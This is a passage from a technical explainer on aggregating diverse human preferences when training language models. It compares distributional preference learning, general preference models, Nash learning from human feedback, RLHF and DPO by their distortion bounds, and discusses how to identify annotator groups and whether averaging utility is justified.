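Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores, which should widen when the two standards conflict. Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of the range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Without the pessimistic ranking, the same version did worse than the ordinary model on jailbreaks, at 32.1%, so the improvement came from caution about disputed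 responses. This caution, if applied everywhere, would lower the ranking of any answer that divides people, including the expert answer above.

### Majority cycles and models without a single score

A population can have circular preferences even if every person in it is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. A single score per response can't represent this cycle.

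A general preference model avoids this by taking two responses together and predicting which one people will choose. Most such models are language models that read both responses in one prompt, which makes them prone to position bias. They are also slow, because ten responses form 45 pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead give each response a list of numbers and calculate preferences from the lists, so ten responses need only ten passes through the model. With two numbers per response, x and y, the log-odds that response i beats response j are

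x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j.

If y is the same for every response, the formula reduces to a difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the three responses in the cycle are points spaced evenly around a circle, each beats the next by the same margin, and a suitable radius makes that margin two to one. With enough numbers per response, the formula can fit any pattern of pairwise preferences.

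Zhang and colleagues report that their model predicted cyclic preferences with nearly perfect accuracy, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Their model also beat the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, but each prompt there has only two responses, so that improvement probably has little to do with cycles.

Without a single score, a developer can't just train a language model to maximise a reward. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a different goal, called Nash learning from human feedback. It is based on a game in which two players each submit a policy, and the winner is the one whose responses people prefer more often. The goal is to find a policy that no opponent can beat on average, while keeping both players close to the reference policy. IPO also maximises a win rate, but against a fixed pool of responses.

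Without the reference policy, the solution to the X, Y, Z example is to write each response a third of the time. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences, call this kind of solution a maximal lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the lottery puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner if there is one. It would therefore choose the expert answer to the technical question, which has the highest average utility. If everyone always picked the answer they preferred, it would also choose the blunt answer to the diagnosis question, even though another answer has higher average utility.

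### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues compared these methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose up to half the achievable utility.

The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same parameter k, and that data are unlimited. It covers one prompt at a time and lets the policy set the probability of every response freely. DPO and RLHF are equivalent in this setting.

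Suppose a person choosing between their best and worst possible responses picks the worst one 1% of the time. Then k is about 4.6, and the formulas give the following distortions.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least 2.34 | at least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | between 3.1 and 5.5 | can grow exponentially with k |

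Every method loses something because choice frequency isn't proportional to utility. When two responses are nearly equal, the logistic curve rises by k/4, or 1.15, per unit of utility. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it rises by only 0.49. Per unit of utility, slight preferences therefore affect the records up to 2.34 times as much as the strongest ones. In general this factor is

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)).

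The proof that no method can do better uses a population with a small, passionate minority. Suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. Choices between every pair then split evenly, so the data can't identify the special response, although its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other.

Nash learning loses at most this factor. Its policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, and converting that win rate into utilities introduces the factor once.

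RLHF has no such guarantee. With no limit on distance, it picks the response with the highest Borda count. That response does better against the pool than the best response, but it may lose to the best response directly. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare both responses with the pool, which applies the factor twice and gives an upper bound of 2.34 squared, or 5.5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that when voters follow the Plackett–Luce model, the Borda count has a tighter bound of twice the factor, or 4.7. Gölz and colleagues let some responses appear in the data more often than others, so the tighter bound may not cover every case in their analysis.

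RLHF does worse when the policy must stay close to the reference policy, as a simplified version of the paper's example shows. Suppose 96% of people value response P at 1, Q at 0.2 and R at 0, while the other 4% value R at 1 and both P and Q at 0. With k at 4.6, Q wins 69% of direct comparisons with R. But R wins 4.9% of comparisons with P, while Q wins only 4.4%, because the 4% almost always choose R over P. If nearly all the training pairs include P, the reward model will score R slightly above Q.

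That error wouldn't matter if the tuned model could write P, which has by far the highest score. But if the reference policy almost never writes P, a tuned model that stays close to it can only choose between Q and R, and RLHF shifts probability to R. R's average utility is 0.04, compared with 0.19 for Q. Nash learning would choose Q because it uses the direct comparison between Q and R.

The example depends on a mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the model writes. This can easily happen when developers reuse pairs written by other models. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how bad RLHF can be if the pairs come from the reference policy. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited.

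These are worst cases and don't measure how much utility real models lose. Even Nash learning's bound depends on people making mistakes. As k increases, choices become more consistent and contain less information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, so the bound keeps rising.

The bound also covers only the average over the whole population. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that it doesn't extend to subgroups, and ask whether a method could give the same guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. Chatbots with user accounts can use settings and past conversations to answer different people differently. In the technical example, giving each person their favourite answer would raise average utility from 6 to 7.1. But training separately for every combination of groups could require up to 2^K learning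 problems for K groups, each with only a fraction of the data.

### Finding the groups

To serve groups separately, a developer has to know that they exist. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows why pairwise data may not reveal the groups when each annotator supplies one anonymous choice. For example, two equal groups with exactly opposite tastes split every pair evenly, just as an indifferent population would.

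Asking people to choose among three responses solves the problem. Suppose half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, equally strongly, and each sees a short, a medium and a long answer. Each person's utilities for the three are either −s, 0 and s or the reverse, and their choices follow the softmax formula.

| Strength of taste (s) | Share choosing the first answer in any pair | Share choosing the medium answer out of three |
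|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 24% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% |

The medium answer is everyone's second choice when tastes are strong, so its share shows how divided the population is. The general theorem comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to language models. In an unlimited population, one choice per person from at least three options is enough to determine the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires utility to be a weighted sum of known features that vary enough between responses. The options people see can't depend on their tastes, and extreme tastes can't be too common.

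Many pairwise choices from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has very many of them.

Chidambaram and colleagues turned this into a training method that alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, then trains a separate DPO model for each group, weighting every annotator's choices by those probabilities. They tested it on simulated annotators who each had one of three personalities, two of them opposites and the third unrelated. For the opposite personalities, training on choices among three options gave 58.4% accuracy for both, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% when training on pairs. For the third, training on pairs gave slightly higher accuracy. Models trained with the true group labels reached between 71% and 77%. The improvement for the opposite personalities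 is in the direction the theory predicts, but a choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two anyway.

Even a stable 60–40 split could arise without two opposed groups, if 20% of annotators firmly preferred the first answer and the other 80% had no preference but had to pick one and split evenly. *What Does Disagreement Mean* (2026) shows that no estimator can distinguish lasting disagreement from such forced choices using only anonymous choices between two options. Asking the same annotators the same question again would help, because those with firm preferences would tend to repeat their answers.

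### The case for averaging

The Borda count may be a reasonable compromise when everyone has to use the same model. In the technical example, the expert answer is useless to 40% of people, while the plain answer is somewhat useful to everyone. A public health service might well choose the plain answer, even though its average utility is less than half that of the expert answer.

Giving strong preferences their full weight has risks too. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. If a developer weighted preferences by their reported strength, annotators would also have a reason to exaggerate.

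A deeper objection is that average utility may not mean anything. The diagnosis example assumes that a difference of 0.8 for one person matters eight times as much as a difference of 0.1 for another. Welfare economists have long disagreed about such comparisons. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could establish them, and Kenneth Arrow excluded them from his work on voting. John Harsanyi defended them, arguing that people can compare their own satisfaction with someone else's by imagining themselves in that person's position.

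The choice of scale can determine the result. Suppose a developer gives everyone equal influence by setting each person's worse answer to 0 and their better one to 1. The blunt answer then averages 0.6 and the tactful one 0.4, so the majority's choice also has the higher average utility.

Better data wouldn't settle this. With Fox's theorem, a developer can learn how strong each group's preferences are relative to the randomness in its choices, but someone who chooses erratically may care just as much as someone who chooses consistently. A developer can ask one person which of their own preferences across prompts matters more, but no annotator can say with the same authority which of two people's preferences matters more.

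Some alternatives to averaging utility also require comparing utilities between groups. Chidambaram and colleagues build one model for all their groups by minimising the largest regret, meaning the most that any group loses compared with a model trained for that group alone. This would favour the tactful answer, with which the majority loses 0.1, over the blunt one, with which the minority loses 0.8. But a developer can tell which loss is larger only by measuring both groups' utilities on the same scale.

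Majority rule needs no such scale because it ignores how strongly people prefer an answer. If people always choose the answer they prefer, Nash learning without a reference policy would give the blunt answer to everyone who asked about their diagnosis, however much the 40% disliked it.
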